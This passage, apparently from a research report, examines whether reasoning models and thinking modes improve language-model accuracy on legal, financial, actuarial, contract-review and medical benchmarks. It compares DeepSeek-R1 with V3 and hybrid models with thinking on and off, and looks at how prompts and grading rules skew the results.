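R1 and V3 share a base model, so they are the most closely matched pair in the study. R1 did better on 17 of the 18 datasets, which cover 17 tasks, but its lead was usually small, with a median of 4 points on the Chinese datasets. The lead reached about 20 points on only three: multi-hop questions, the judicial exam and reciting statutes. The two models scored nearly the same on legal calculation, single-defendant judgments and matching arguments.

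The format of the multi-hop and exam questions may exaggerate the difference. Both kinds can have more than one correct option, so if a model has to select exactly the right set, misjudging one option makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges each of four options correctly 82% of the time, independently, would get 45% of questions right (0.82⁴), which is V3's score on the multi-hop questions. At 92% per option, it would get 72% right, which is R1's score. R1's 27-point lead could therefore come from a lead of only 10 points per option.

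R1's multi-hop score also seems to leave out some questions. Accuracy on 200 questions must be a multiple of 0.5%, but R1's unrounded score is 71.67%. That matches 129 right answers out of 180, perhaps because the marking program could not read the other 20. Even if all 20 were wrong, R1 would score 64.5% and keep a large lead. The missing answers matter more on legal calculation, where R1's 90.54% matches 201 right answers out of 222, although the test has 234 questions. Counting the other 12 as wrong would lower R1's score to 85.9%, below V3's 88.0%.

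The prompts probably also lowered the general models' scores. For the calculation and multi-hop questions, Yu and colleagues told every model to give only the letters of its answer. A reasoning model works through the question before it writes those letters, but a general model that follows the instruction writes no steps. On questions of Taiwanese family and inheritance law, Yu, Huang and Shao (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its steps, significantly improved accuracy in a test of four chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o. R1's lead over V3 might shrink if V3 could write out its steps.

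The English tasks separate recall from application better than the Chinese ones. When the prompt contained the main text needed for the task, R1 led V3 by 8.7 points on the tax statute, 8.1 on Supreme Court holdings and 3.6 on human rights arguments. R1 led by 0.9 points when the model had to recall an earlier case and by 2.1 when it had to recall the ethics rules. The 0.9-point lead is one question out of 108, well within sampling error. As on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, R1 gained more on application than on recall.

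One English task resembles the graphic designer's question about her van: given the statute and some facts, how much tax does a person owe? Yu and colleagues scored it by the average of a squared error,

error = [ln(1 + correct tax) − ln(1 + model's answer)]²

so lower is better. R1 scored 0.25, GPT-4o 1.21 and V3 2.31. R1's advantage looks enormous, but a few bad answers can dominate such an average. If the correct tax is $20,000 and a model answers zero, the error on that question is about 98, which adds 1.0 to the average over 96 questions. Two mistakes of this kind would account for the whole gap between V3 and R1.

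### Why did R1 recite statutes better?

In the recitation task, the model is given the number of an article in a Chinese statute and must reproduce its text. This tests recall with almost no application, yet R1 scored 20 points higher than V3. The score, Rouge-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the real article share in the same order. Legal provisions have so much phrasing in common that an answer with the wrong article can still earn some credit, so R1's 55.9% is not the percentage of articles it recited correctly.

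Thinking time alone is a poor explanation, because the other reasoning models did no better than general models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 22.8%, below GPT-4o's 26.7%, and QwQ-32B-Preview was about level with Alibaba's larger general model. Still, thinking may help R1 retrieve articles that it has stored but cannot produce immediately. It could write out neighbouring articles until it reached the right number, as Gemini did with the kings of Nepal.

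R1's additional training is another possible cause. Its fine-tuning examples included factual questions, which may have led it to reproduce text word for word more often or more accurately. V3 may also have paraphrased some articles correctly, which would lower its Rouge-L score.

A larger test found no general advantage for R1 in recalling statutes. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected all 306 Chinese national statutes, including earlier versions, and split them into 64,849 entries. When asked to identify an article's number from its text, V3 was right 56.1% of the time and R1 55.8%. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached only 58.8%. This task is the reverse of reciting an article, and a model can be better at one than the other. But if R1 had simply memorized more Chinese law than V3, it should have led here too.

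R1's mistakes also suggest that it has trouble retrieving what it has learned. In 73% of the 30 failed recitations that Yu and colleagues examined, R1 confused one article with another, and in 17% it invented an article. For example, when asked for Article 17 of the law on women's rights, it gave Article 15.

### A reasoning model that often lost to GPT-4o

OpenAI built o1-mini as a smaller and cheaper reasoning model than o1-preview. It did worse than GPT-4o on 12 of the 18 datasets, including the judicial exam (25.9% against 41.3%) and reciting statutes (12.6% against 26.7%). But it beat GPT-4o by 27 points on legal calculation and did slightly better on applying the US tax statute.

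o1-mini's judgment predictions suggest that it has weak legal knowledge. In the CMDL cases, which have several defendants, it scored 82% for naming the charges, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. It scored 31% for identifying the articles of law behind those charges, compared with 81% for GPT-4o, even though the prompt listed the candidate articles. A small model with reasoning training can apparently calculate well but lack legal knowledge that a larger general model has.

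The larger o1-preview outperformed GPT-4o on 15 of the 18 datasets and o1-mini on 17. Its largest lead over o1-mini was 29 points, on the judicial exam. The gap between OpenAI's two reasoning models was larger than the gap between R1 and V3 on that exam.

### What R1 got wrong

Yu and colleagues also read R1's chains of thought on questions it had failed, usually 30 from each task. Some errors came from outdated law. In one criminal case, R1 used an old version of the relevant article to work out the sentence for running a gambling house.

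Other errors came from misreading the issue. When R1 had to match a plaintiff's argument with the defence that answered it, 93% of its wrong choices were about a different subject. In a property case, R1 identified the parties' disagreement over how to divide their common property but missed the dispute over the nature of that property, which the division depended on.

R1 also invented facts to fill gaps in its knowledge. One question asked whether the case *Lovern v. Edwards* supported a statement about what a reasonable jury could find. R1 wrote in its chain of thought that it had no access to the details of the case, assumed that the case probably discussed the point, and incorrectly answered yes. gpt-oss-20b made a similar guess about a fellowship year.

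The analysis covers only R1's errors, so it does not show whether V3 makes the same ones. V3 probably also relies on outdated law, since the two models share a base. Excessive reasoning is more likely to be specific to reasoning models. Yu and colleagues found examples of it in the ethics questions, where R1 added irrelevant details, and in argument matching, the only dataset on which R1 scored below V3.

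Faulty legal reasoning is also common when models must build a whole argument. *CourtReasoner* (2025), which uses tasks that experts annotated from US court opinions, reports that more than 60% of frontier models' outputs contained invalid arguments.

### Financial calculations

Many finance questions have a single correct number as their answer, and R1's training rewarded correct answers to questions of this kind. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,238 such questions in *FinanceReasoning* and classed 238 as hard. In one example, a hedge fund starts with $120 million and earns 35% in a year. It charges a management fee of 2% of its year-end assets, plus 20% of the profit that remains after subtracting the management fee and a 5% "hurdle", the return that investors receive before the fund shares in the profit. The task is to calculate what the investors earn.

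1. The fund grows to $162 million, a profit of $42 million.
2. The management fee is 2% of $162 million, or $3.24 million.
3. The hurdle is 5% of the initial $120 million, or $6 million.
4. The profit above the hurdle is 42 − 3.24 − 6 = $32.76 million, and the fund takes 20% of it, about $6.55 million.
5. The investors keep 42 − 3.24 − 6.55 = $32.21 million.

Each step is easy, but a model that applies the management fee to the initial investment instead of the final assets will get every later step wrong.

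Tang and colleagues also checked four existing financial datasets. They corrected wrong reference answers, clarified ambiguous questions and tightened the marking rules. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after these changes.

| Dataset | Questions | Hard questions | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | R1's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 6 | 61.8 → 85.4 | 60.9 → 87.4 | −0.9 → 2.0 |
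| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 0 | 89.2 → 91.7 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 0.3 → 2.1 |
| FinCode | 47 | 14 | 80.9 → 87.7 | 83.0 → 95.7 | 2.1 → 8.0 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 62 | 58.5 → 59.5 | 71.0 → 83.5 | 12.5 → 24.0 |

R1's lead over V3 is largest on the datasets with many hard questions. CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA consist almost entirely of easy and medium questions, and V3 does nearly as well as R1 on them. FinanceMath has the highest share of hard questions, and R1 leads by 24 points on it after the corrections, which is comparable to its lead on the Chinese judicial exam.

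Before the corrections, the lead on the same test was half that size. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the mark when the reference answer is wrong, so errors in a benchmark tend to hide the better model's advantage. Tang and colleagues revised 30% of the FinanceMath questions. But both models gained more than 23 points on CodeFinQA, where the team revised only 14% of the questions, so the new marking rules must also have had a large effect.

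A general model can also raise its score on these tasks without reasoning training. Tang and colleagues wrote a library of 3,133 financial functions in Python, and access to it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.2% to 91.6%. GPT-4o had evidently lost many marks because it lacked the right formula or did not recall it in the right form.

Reasoning models had trouble with numerical precision. OpenAI's o1 got the best result on the hard problems, 89.1%, when it wrote its solution as a program. R1 improved from 83.2% to 87.8% when a second model turned its reasoning into code. A calculation task therefore needs knowledge, reasoning and exact arithmetic, and a tool can do the arithmetic with little added effort.

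### Financial sentiment

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) found no benefit from reasoning on a financial task that involved no calculations. The two researchers, from the asset manager BlackRock, asked models to label 4,845 sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Five to eight people with financial knowledge had already labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

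The comparison covered two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and one reasoning model, o3-mini. Each model labeled sentences under four prompts, which asked for the label alone, the label after a short chain of thought, the label after a long chain of thought, or the label followed by an explanation. GPT-4o did best when it gave only the label. Under that prompt, it matched the human label on 77% of the sentences, while o3-mini matched it on 67%.

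Comparing prompts within one model is more informative than comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini, because the weights stay the same. The table shows the average F1 over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and prompt | Sentences with 50–65% agreement among annotators | Sentences with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, label only | 0.561 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o, long chain of thought | 0.505 | 0.866 |
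| GPT-4.1, label only | 0.552 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4.1, long chain of thought | 0.534 | 0.799 |
| o3-mini, label only | 0.504 | 0.797 |

Asking for a long chain of thought lowered the scores of both general models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Vamvourellis and Mehta suggest that reasoning does less harm on ambiguous sentences, where annotators disagree. That holds for GPT-4.1, but long chains lowered GPT-4o's score more on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. The "label only" prompt did not stop o3-mini from reasoning, so the study did not measure how that model performs without it.

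Most of o3-mini's errors come from labelling neutral sentences as positive. It did this with about 43% of neutral sentences, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, but it also recognised 95% of positive sentences, compared with GPT-4o's 80%. o3-mini therefore seems to have a lower threshold for labelling a sentence positive, rather than simply a poorer understanding of the sentences. Human annotators also have trouble distinguishing positive from neutral sentences, and agreed on only 75% of these choices.

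Longer reasoning may sometimes be sounder than the human label. Annotators generally labeled a 1% rise in sales positive, but models with longer chains of thought sometimes labeled it neutral, reasoning that such a small rise might not matter. Vamvourellis and Mehta describe this as economically sound. In other cases, the reasoning went well beyond the text. For example, o3-mini treated a neutral sentence about a company's presence in a few American towns as a sign of growth.

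The labels record people's impressions, and the dataset doesn't include what happened to share prices. The study therefore shows that thinking first made these models worse at matching a quick human reading, but not whether it made them worse at judging the news. The human reading may be what a firm needs if it wants to track how investors will react to a headline.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that o3-mini did much worse when it wrote more. With the label-only prompt, its F1 was 0.802 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest outputs and 0.464 on the fifth with the longest. But the difficulty of some sentences may explain both the longer outputs and the errors.

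### Confounding between released models

The Zhejiang results can support opposite conclusions, depending on which models a reader compares. For each pair of models, the table shows how many of the 18 datasets the reasoning model did better on.

| Reasoning model | General model | Reasoning model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 17 |
| o1-preview | GPT-4o | 15 |
| o1-mini | GPT-4o | 6 |
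| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-72B | 5 |

The reasoning models in the last two rows are smaller than most of the models they are compared with. QwQ-32B-Preview has fewer than half as many parameters as the general model beside it, and OpenAI designed o1-mini to be cheap. Size affects how many facts a model can store, so these results may reflect the knowledge of small models more than the effect of reasoning. The comparison of o3-mini with GPT-4o on financial sentiment has the same problem.

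The models also differ in their training data. R1 scored 20 points higher than o1-preview on the Chinese judicial exam, although both are reasoning models and did about equally well in English. DeepSeek probably trained on more Chinese legal text. The *CLAW* results support this, since the four Chinese models ranked highest at identifying articles, even though two of them, V3 and Qwen2.5-Max, are general models.

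Release dates matter too, particularly in law. A model trained only on data from before an amendment will give the old article, with or without reasoning training. The BlackRock study used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, o3-mini from January 2025 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. OpenAI made many other changes to its models over that period. When GPT-4.1 wrote a chain of thought first, it started to mislabel neutral sentences much as o3-mini did. Vamvourellis and Mehta suspect that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 on the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek did with V3.

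Comparing R1 with V3 avoids most of these problems, and the results are the best evidence here that a reasoning model can have a real advantage in law and finance. The advantage is large on multi-part exam questions and hard calculations, and small on most other tasks. But as with the law questions in MMLU-Pro, the comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of longer thinking. Specialist reasoning models such as Legal-R1 and the financial model DianJin-R1 introduce another difference, because their developers also trained them on legal or financial material.

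### Newer models

All these scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. o1 already scored 89.1% on the hard problems in *FinanceReasoning*, which leaves later models little room to improve. The best models can probably solve nearly all financial calculations of this kind, at least when they can run code.

*Legal-R1* (2026) describes a legal model that searches for evidence and is unrelated to the Zhejiang model of the same name. It compares this model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and GPT-5.4-Mini on LexEval and LawBench, the benchmarks that supplied Zhejiang's multi-hop, calculation and recitation tasks. The paper calls these two baselines "general" because they do not specialise in law, whether or not they have had reasoning training, so this comparison does not extend the one between R1 and V3.

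Two other recent benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and PRBench, do not provide a current equivalent of R1's 21-point lead over V3 on the judicial exam. AA-Omniscience combines law and business with other subjects, and PRBench tests open-ended legal and financial answers instead of exam questions.

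## The same model with thinking on and off

Testing one hybrid model with thinking on and off avoids most of the confounding that comes from comparing separately released models, because the model's size, training data and legal or medical knowledge stay the same. If the prompt and grading also stay the same, any difference in scores must come from the thinking or from chance.

### What the switch does

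Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the software turns thinking off by placing an empty thinking section at the start of the model's reply, which the model has learned to follow directly with its answer.

Turning thinking off usually removes the separate chain of thought, but the model may still write out its reasoning in the answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) searched the answers of Qwen3 models for words that suggest reflection. A second model found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers flagged with thinking off, but in none of the answers from an older general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found explicit reasoning steps in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions with thinking off.

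The settings also differ between providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 moral dilemmas to five models in two settings each.

| Model | "Off" setting | "On" setting | Mean thinking tokens when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no thinking requested | budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | effort "none" | effort "medium" | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | level "minimal" | level "low" | 532 |
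| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off | on | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | on | 2,639 |

Gemini 3 Flash still thinks a little at "minimal", its lowest level. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be tested with thinking off because its lowest level is "low". The models differ even more with thinking on, where Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many thinking tokens as Claude. Each model's two scores can still be compared with each other, but a bigger change in one model than in another may only mean that it thought for longer.

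Thinking changed the yes-or-no verdict on 1% of the dilemmas for Claude and 9% for Qwen3.5. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one. On the 21 dilemmas that divided the models when thinking was off, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 out of ten to 6.7 when thinking was on. Madur cautions that this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

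### Actuarial exam questions

Actuaries calculate the cost of risks for insurers and pension funds. Schmidt (2026), in *ActuBench*, had language models write exam questions from the international actuarial syllabus and notes on Wikipedia articles. A separate model checked the questions. From a pool of 200 multiple-choice questions, he kept the 100 on which the tested models did worst. Forty-six of these are calculations.

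In one example, the logarithm of a random quantity X follows a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and variance 0.09. The task is to find the mean and variance of the logarithm of Y = 4X².

1. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln 4 + 2 ln X.
2. The mean is 1.386 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.786.
3. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so the variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36.

The wrong options match typical slips, such as leaving out ln 4 or doubling the variance instead of quadrupling it.

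Schmidt tested 50 models, including six pairs in which the same model ran with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost, while most of the others gained 1 to 4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2. Without Opus, the mean gain would be about 1.6 points. With 100 questions, the Opus gain would be statistically significant under an exact test, but a gain of 4 points or fewer would not.

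The choice of questions probably makes the average gain look larger. If thinking made no difference on the 100 easier questions that Schmidt left out, the gain over the whole pool would be half as large, which is less than 2 points.

The "off" settings may have had the opposite effect. Schmidt lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as a standard model without thinking, although its thinking level can't go below "low". If Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to one of the six pairs, also did some thinking in its standard version, the study understates the gain for that pair. Schmidt also excluded five models because his software could not read their answers. Four were reasoning models or models run with thinking on, and some of their output exceeded the token limit. In practice, such failures would reduce the gain from thinking.

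Using a different model could also give a high score. OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini scored 98%, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, and answered all 100 questions for about nine cents. The most expensive of the four models with that score cost more than $1.50.

### The effect of a letter-only prompt

Schmidt told every model to reply with only the letter of its answer, much as Yu and colleagues did for Chinese legal calculations. This may have lowered the "off" scores and made the gain from thinking look larger, because with thinking off, a model that followed the instruction could not write out the mean and variance of ln Y before answering.

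It is hard to tell by how much. When Lei and colleagues told five models with thinking off to give only the answer, accuracy on open-ended tasks fell by about 15 points on average. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable, so the restriction may have had little effect in Schmidt's test as well. But his calculations resemble open-ended tasks in that they take several steps.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score even when the model writes nothing before its answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer immediately and justify the answer afterwards. Although the justification came too late to help produce the answer, scores rose in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B went from 27.5% to 37.2% on MMLU-Pro, though most other models gained about a point or less on that benchmark. A different "off"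 prompt could therefore noticeably change a gain of 1 to 4 points from thinking.

In a separate test, Schmidt removed the answer options from 100 other questions, all of them calculations, and asked the models for brief reasoning followed by a final answer. A language model compared that answer with the correct one. The best score was 87%, and the models ranked differently than on the multiple-choice test. Several leading models scored 10 to 15 points lower, while some weaker models scored 10 to 20 points higher.

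The strongest reasoning models scored about 85% on the open-ended questions, and strong models without reasoning scored about 70%. This gap is much larger than the mean gain on the multiple-choice test, even though every model could write out its working. But the gap is between different models, and Schmidt does not report the gain from turning thinking on for the open-ended test. He also did not select these questions for being the hardest, so the lower top score reflects a different set of questions as well as the lack of answer options.

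### Korean licensing exams

*From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces KMMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the exams for 14 Korean professional licences. The default prompt in both modes is to reason step by step, which avoids the problem of the letter-only prompt. The comparison is therefore between short visible working and a long chain of thought. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when thinking is turned on. EXAONE is a model from the Korean company LG.

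| Licence | Questions | Qwen3-235B | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant | 208 | +13.5 | +10.6 | +10.6 | −2.4 |
| Customs broker | 159 | +8.8 | +17.0 | +7.6 | +0.6 |
| Patent attorney | 109 | +11.9 | +9.2 | +11.0 | 0.0 |
| Tax accountant | 238 | +12.2 | +4.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |
| Doctor of Korean medicine | 288 | +7.6 | +15.6 | +5.6 | +8.7 |
| Physician | 150 | +3.3 | +3.3 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
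| Lawyer | 150 | +3.3 | −4.0 | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| Judicial scrivener | 198 | +5.1 | +2.0 | −5.6 | 0.0 |
| Insurance claims adjuster | 120 | −0.8 | +6.7 | −7.5 | +4.2 |
| All 14 exams | 2,822 | +6.1 | +7.7 | +3.2 | +2.3 |

Three of the four models gained more than 10 points on the accountancy exam, and Hong and colleagues attribute these gains to the calculations it requires. Gains on the physician exam were small because all four models already scored at least 84% with thinking off.

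That does not explain the exams for lawyers and judicial scriveners, who prepare court and registration documents. With thinking off, the four models scored between 33% and 56% on these exams, so they had plenty of room to improve, but thinking brought no consistent gain. Many of the questions are probably information-limited. Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between models' scores on Korean law and on foreign law questions translated into Korean, but only a narrow one in medicine, which varies less between countries. This suggests that the models lack knowledge of Korean law. But three models gained about 10 points on the patent attorney exam, which is also in the legal group.

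Thinking also changed how many exams the models would pass. Most exams require 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 10 exams with thinking off and 12 with it on, and EXAONE went from 3 to 6. Qwen3-14B went from 3 to 2, although its average score rose by about 7 points.

Part of the gain for the Qwen3 models may come from the prompt. With thinking on, the researchers tried both Korean and English prompts and reported the better result. Qwen3-235B scored 1.2 points lower with the Korean prompt, a difference equal to a fifth of its overall gain.

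### Finding clauses in contracts

Contract review often starts with a search for clauses that could create a legal risk. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this search, using 102 contracts and 41 types of clause. The model received a whole contract and a question, such as when the contract renews. It had to copy out the sentences that answered it or reply "no related clause", which was the right reply about 70% of the time.

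The study ran five versions of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Two of them, marked FP8 and AWQ, are compressed copies of the 8B model that need less memory. Overlap is the number of words shared by the model's quotation and the clause the experts chose, divided by the number of words that appear in either. The last column shows how often a model replied "no related clause" when there was one.

| Model | F1, off → on | Overlap, off → on | Missed clauses (%), off → on |
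|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.411 → 0.075 | 0.337 → 0.300 | 21.1 → 19.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 → 0.540 | 0.340 → 0.391 | 24.8 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B FP8 | 0.491 → 0.307 | 0.313 → 0.399 | 28.5 → 10.5 |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 0.475 → 0.187 | 0.303 → 0.374 | 30.6 → 12.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.473 → 0.387 | 0.400 → 0.421 | 17.4 → 11.7 |

With thinking on, all five versions missed fewer clauses and four had better overlap, but F1 fell for four of the five. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overcomplicated a simple task.

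The marking rule could also explain this result. F1 counts a quotation as correct only if it covers the whole clause that the experts marked. Suppose that clause has 20 different words. A model that copies an 80-word paragraph containing it gets credit with an overlap of 25%, while a model that copies only 15 of the 20 words gets no credit with an overlap of 75%. If thinking makes quotations shorter and more precise, overlap can rise while F1 falls.

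The published scores support this explanation. Liu and colleagues also report F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to finding every clause, and the share of clauses a model quoted in full can be calculated from F1 and F2. For Qwen3 14B, that share fell from about 39% to 31% with thinking on, while the share it missed fell from 17% to 12%. The share for which it quoted something but not the whole clause rose from 44% to 58%, and this share rose in all five pairs.

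Thinking may have helped the larger models be more useful to lawyers than their F1 scores suggest, because an incomplete quotation may still lead a lawyer to the right page, whereas a false "no related clause" hides the risk. Thinking clearly harmed the 4B model. The share of clauses it quoted in full fell from about a third to about 5%, and its overlap also fell.

### Easy questions and hard puzzles

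Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared thinking on very easy questions with thinking on hard problems in *OptimalThinkingBench*. The easy set has 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects and 133 simple mathematics problems. The hard set has 11 kinds of puzzle, including games, graphs and logic, and 60 competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Easy questions, off → on | Thinking tokens per easy question | Hard problems, off → on |
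|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 → 93.8 | 1,519 | 6.9 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 → 98.1 | 1,588 | 14.0 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 → 98.3 | 1,632 | 18.9 → 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 → 99.3 | 706 | 32.1 → 58.3 |

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a general question for the easy set only if a model without thinking answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They included a task in the hard set only if Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the far larger Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 points. This selection inflates those two models' gains on the hard set, but Claude, which wasn't used to select tasks, still gained 26 points.

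Only 11 of the 100 reasoning tasks that the researchers considered qualified for the hard set, because thinking did not give the small model the required lead over the large one on the other 89. Even on tasks designed to require reasoning, thinking usually did not make up for a large difference in model size.

Longer thinking also didn't reliably bring larger gains. On the easy questions, models thought for longer about engineering and economics than about history, but didn't gain more from it. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased the thinking by about 42 tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analysed 151 runs on seven benchmarks, found that thinking tokens were most worthwhile on tasks whose steps follow one another, and less so on tasks that rely on recall or that models already do well. The exams for accountants, scriveners and physicians roughly follow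 this pattern.

### Results from 2026 models

Newer models still gain from thinking on some specialist tasks. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 74.9% of medical questions correctly with no reasoning and 81.3% at medium effort. When the study added misleading statements to the questions, thinking made GPT-5.4 slightly less likely to be misled but made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more likely to be. At medium effort, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the success rate of one kind of misleading statement also rose, from 37.5% to 54.0%.

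Gains on open-ended health questions can be smaller. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that turning thinking on raised the scores of Google's Gemma 4 31B by 0.85 and 4.05 points on two versions of HealthBench, a test marked against physicians' criteria. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that thinking usually helped models judge answers to Chinese legal questions. However, some of the thinking and non-thinking models it compared were released separately, so their weights may differ.

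Thinking made almost no difference on subtasks in a cybersecurity test. *CT0* (2026) gave two models 171 subtasks from hacking challenges. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 in either mode, and alias3-max solved 96 with thinking off and 97 with it on. The test allowed five iterations per subtask, which may have let a model build on earlier results without a separate chain of thought. On complete challenges, alias3-max improved from 13 of 40 with thinking off to 17 with it on, though each setting had only one run.

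Few studies of professional tasks compare the most recent models with thinking on and off. *TeleMedBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as doctors in simulated online consultations, but the lowest of its five effort settings was "low", not off. Even if scores at "low" and "max" differed little, the first few hundred thinking tokens could still produce a large gain, like the one Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-5 on factual questions.

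### What the training contributes

On/off tests measure what thinking adds to a model after reasoning training, not what the training itself adds. The on/off gain understates the total benefit of making a reasoning model if the training also improved the model's answers with thinking off. If learning both modes made those answers worse, part of the gain only recovers the lost performance.

Some scores suggest that reasoning training helps even with thinking off. On the hard problems in Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking solved 32.1%, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4.1 and 9.8% for GPT-4o. Claude also wrote about three times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o, so it may still have been working through the problems in its answers. But the three models differ in many other ways, including who made them and when.

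Similarly, on the Korean exams, R1 scored 10.6 points higher than V3 across the 14 licences, while the hybrid models gained 2 to 8 points from thinking. R1's training might account for the rest of its lead, or R1 might have benefited more from thinking.

A law firm or insurer that already has a hybrid model can find out how much thinking helps by running a sample of its own questions in both modes. To measure the effect of reasoning training, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without it.

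## Experiments that vary the amount of thinking

Experiments that test a model with several amounts of thinking, rather than only with thinking on and off, can show how accuracy changes as thinking increases and where it stops improving. Most such experiments on professional questions are in medicine.

In these experiments, researchers usually set the maximum number of thinking tokens, not the number a model uses. A model that finishes thinking after 600 tokens generates the same response under a limit of 1,000 as under a limit of 8,000, but a limit of 200 cuts it off.

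### Five medical benchmarks

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*. They tested 25 text models on five benchmarks that they graded by difficulty. The models included general models, general reasoning models and models with medical training.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task | Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
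| PubMedQA | 500 | Answer a research question from a paper's abstract | yes, no or maybe | easy |
| MedQA | 1,273 | US medical licensing questions | one of 5 options | intermediate |
| MedBullets | 308 | Questions in the style of the same exam | one of 5 options | intermediate |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | Expert-level exam questions | one of 10 options | difficult |
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 | Calculate a value from a patient's notes | a number, date or time | difficult |

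The easiest benchmark is also the only one that supplies a text containing the evidence, so difficulty here partly reflects how much a model has to recall. Oh and colleagues added computation in three ways:

1. They raised the limit on the length of a single answer. If a model reached the limit without answering, a program made it answer at once, but no model had to continue after it had finished.
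2. For sequential scaling, they let the model write up to 512 tokens, added "wait", and had it revise and extend its answer, often several times.
3. For parallel scaling, they sampled several answers and chose one by a "shortest majority vote", which divides the number of votes for an answer by the logarithm of the average length of the responses that gave it.

The third rule slightly favours short responses. If three responses averaging 4,000 tokens choose option A and two averaging 200 tokens choose option B, A scores 3 ÷ 8.29 = 0.36 and B scores 2 ÷ 5.30 = 0.38, so B wins. With a smaller difference in length, A would have won.

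### The effect of a longer limit

General models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 typically wrote only about 500 to 1,000 tokens, even though they were prompted to think step by step and the token limit was often much higher. Their accuracy soon stopped rising, but this doesn't show that longer thinking wouldn't help them, because they never thought for longer.

On PubMedQA, reasoning models gained little from a larger reasoning budget, but they gained more on the difficult benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss models kept their reasoning short on PubMedQA and MedQA even when the budget was large. They used much of the budget on harder questions, and their accuracy on those questions rose.

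The limit itself may cause some of this pattern, as in Wu's analysis of budget forcing, because a low limit cuts off more of the long reasoning chains that hard questions need. The results are a good reason not to cap a reasoning model tightly on hard medical questions, but they don't show that it would benefit from thinking longer than it normally does.

The effect of the limit also depended on how developers had trained the model. HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1 are medical reasoning models, but HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on chains of thought from GPT-4o, and m1 on chains from DeepSeek-R1. HuatuoGPT-o1 produced short chains and gained little from a longer limit, although its accuracy was generally high. The 32-billion-parameter m1 used more of its thinking budget and outperformed some larger models on MedXpertQA. Reasoning training did not guarantee a good result, however, as the 7- and 8-billion-parameter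 models distilled from R1 did worse than general models of similar size.

Oh and colleagues ran similar tests on models that can read images, and most gained little from longer thinking. One exception, Alibaba's QVQ, scored lower on simple image questions than on difficult ones. It sometimes replied that it could not see the image. Longer thinking cannot make up for that, but the difficult questions contained enough text for it to work out an answer anyway.

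### Medical training and calculations

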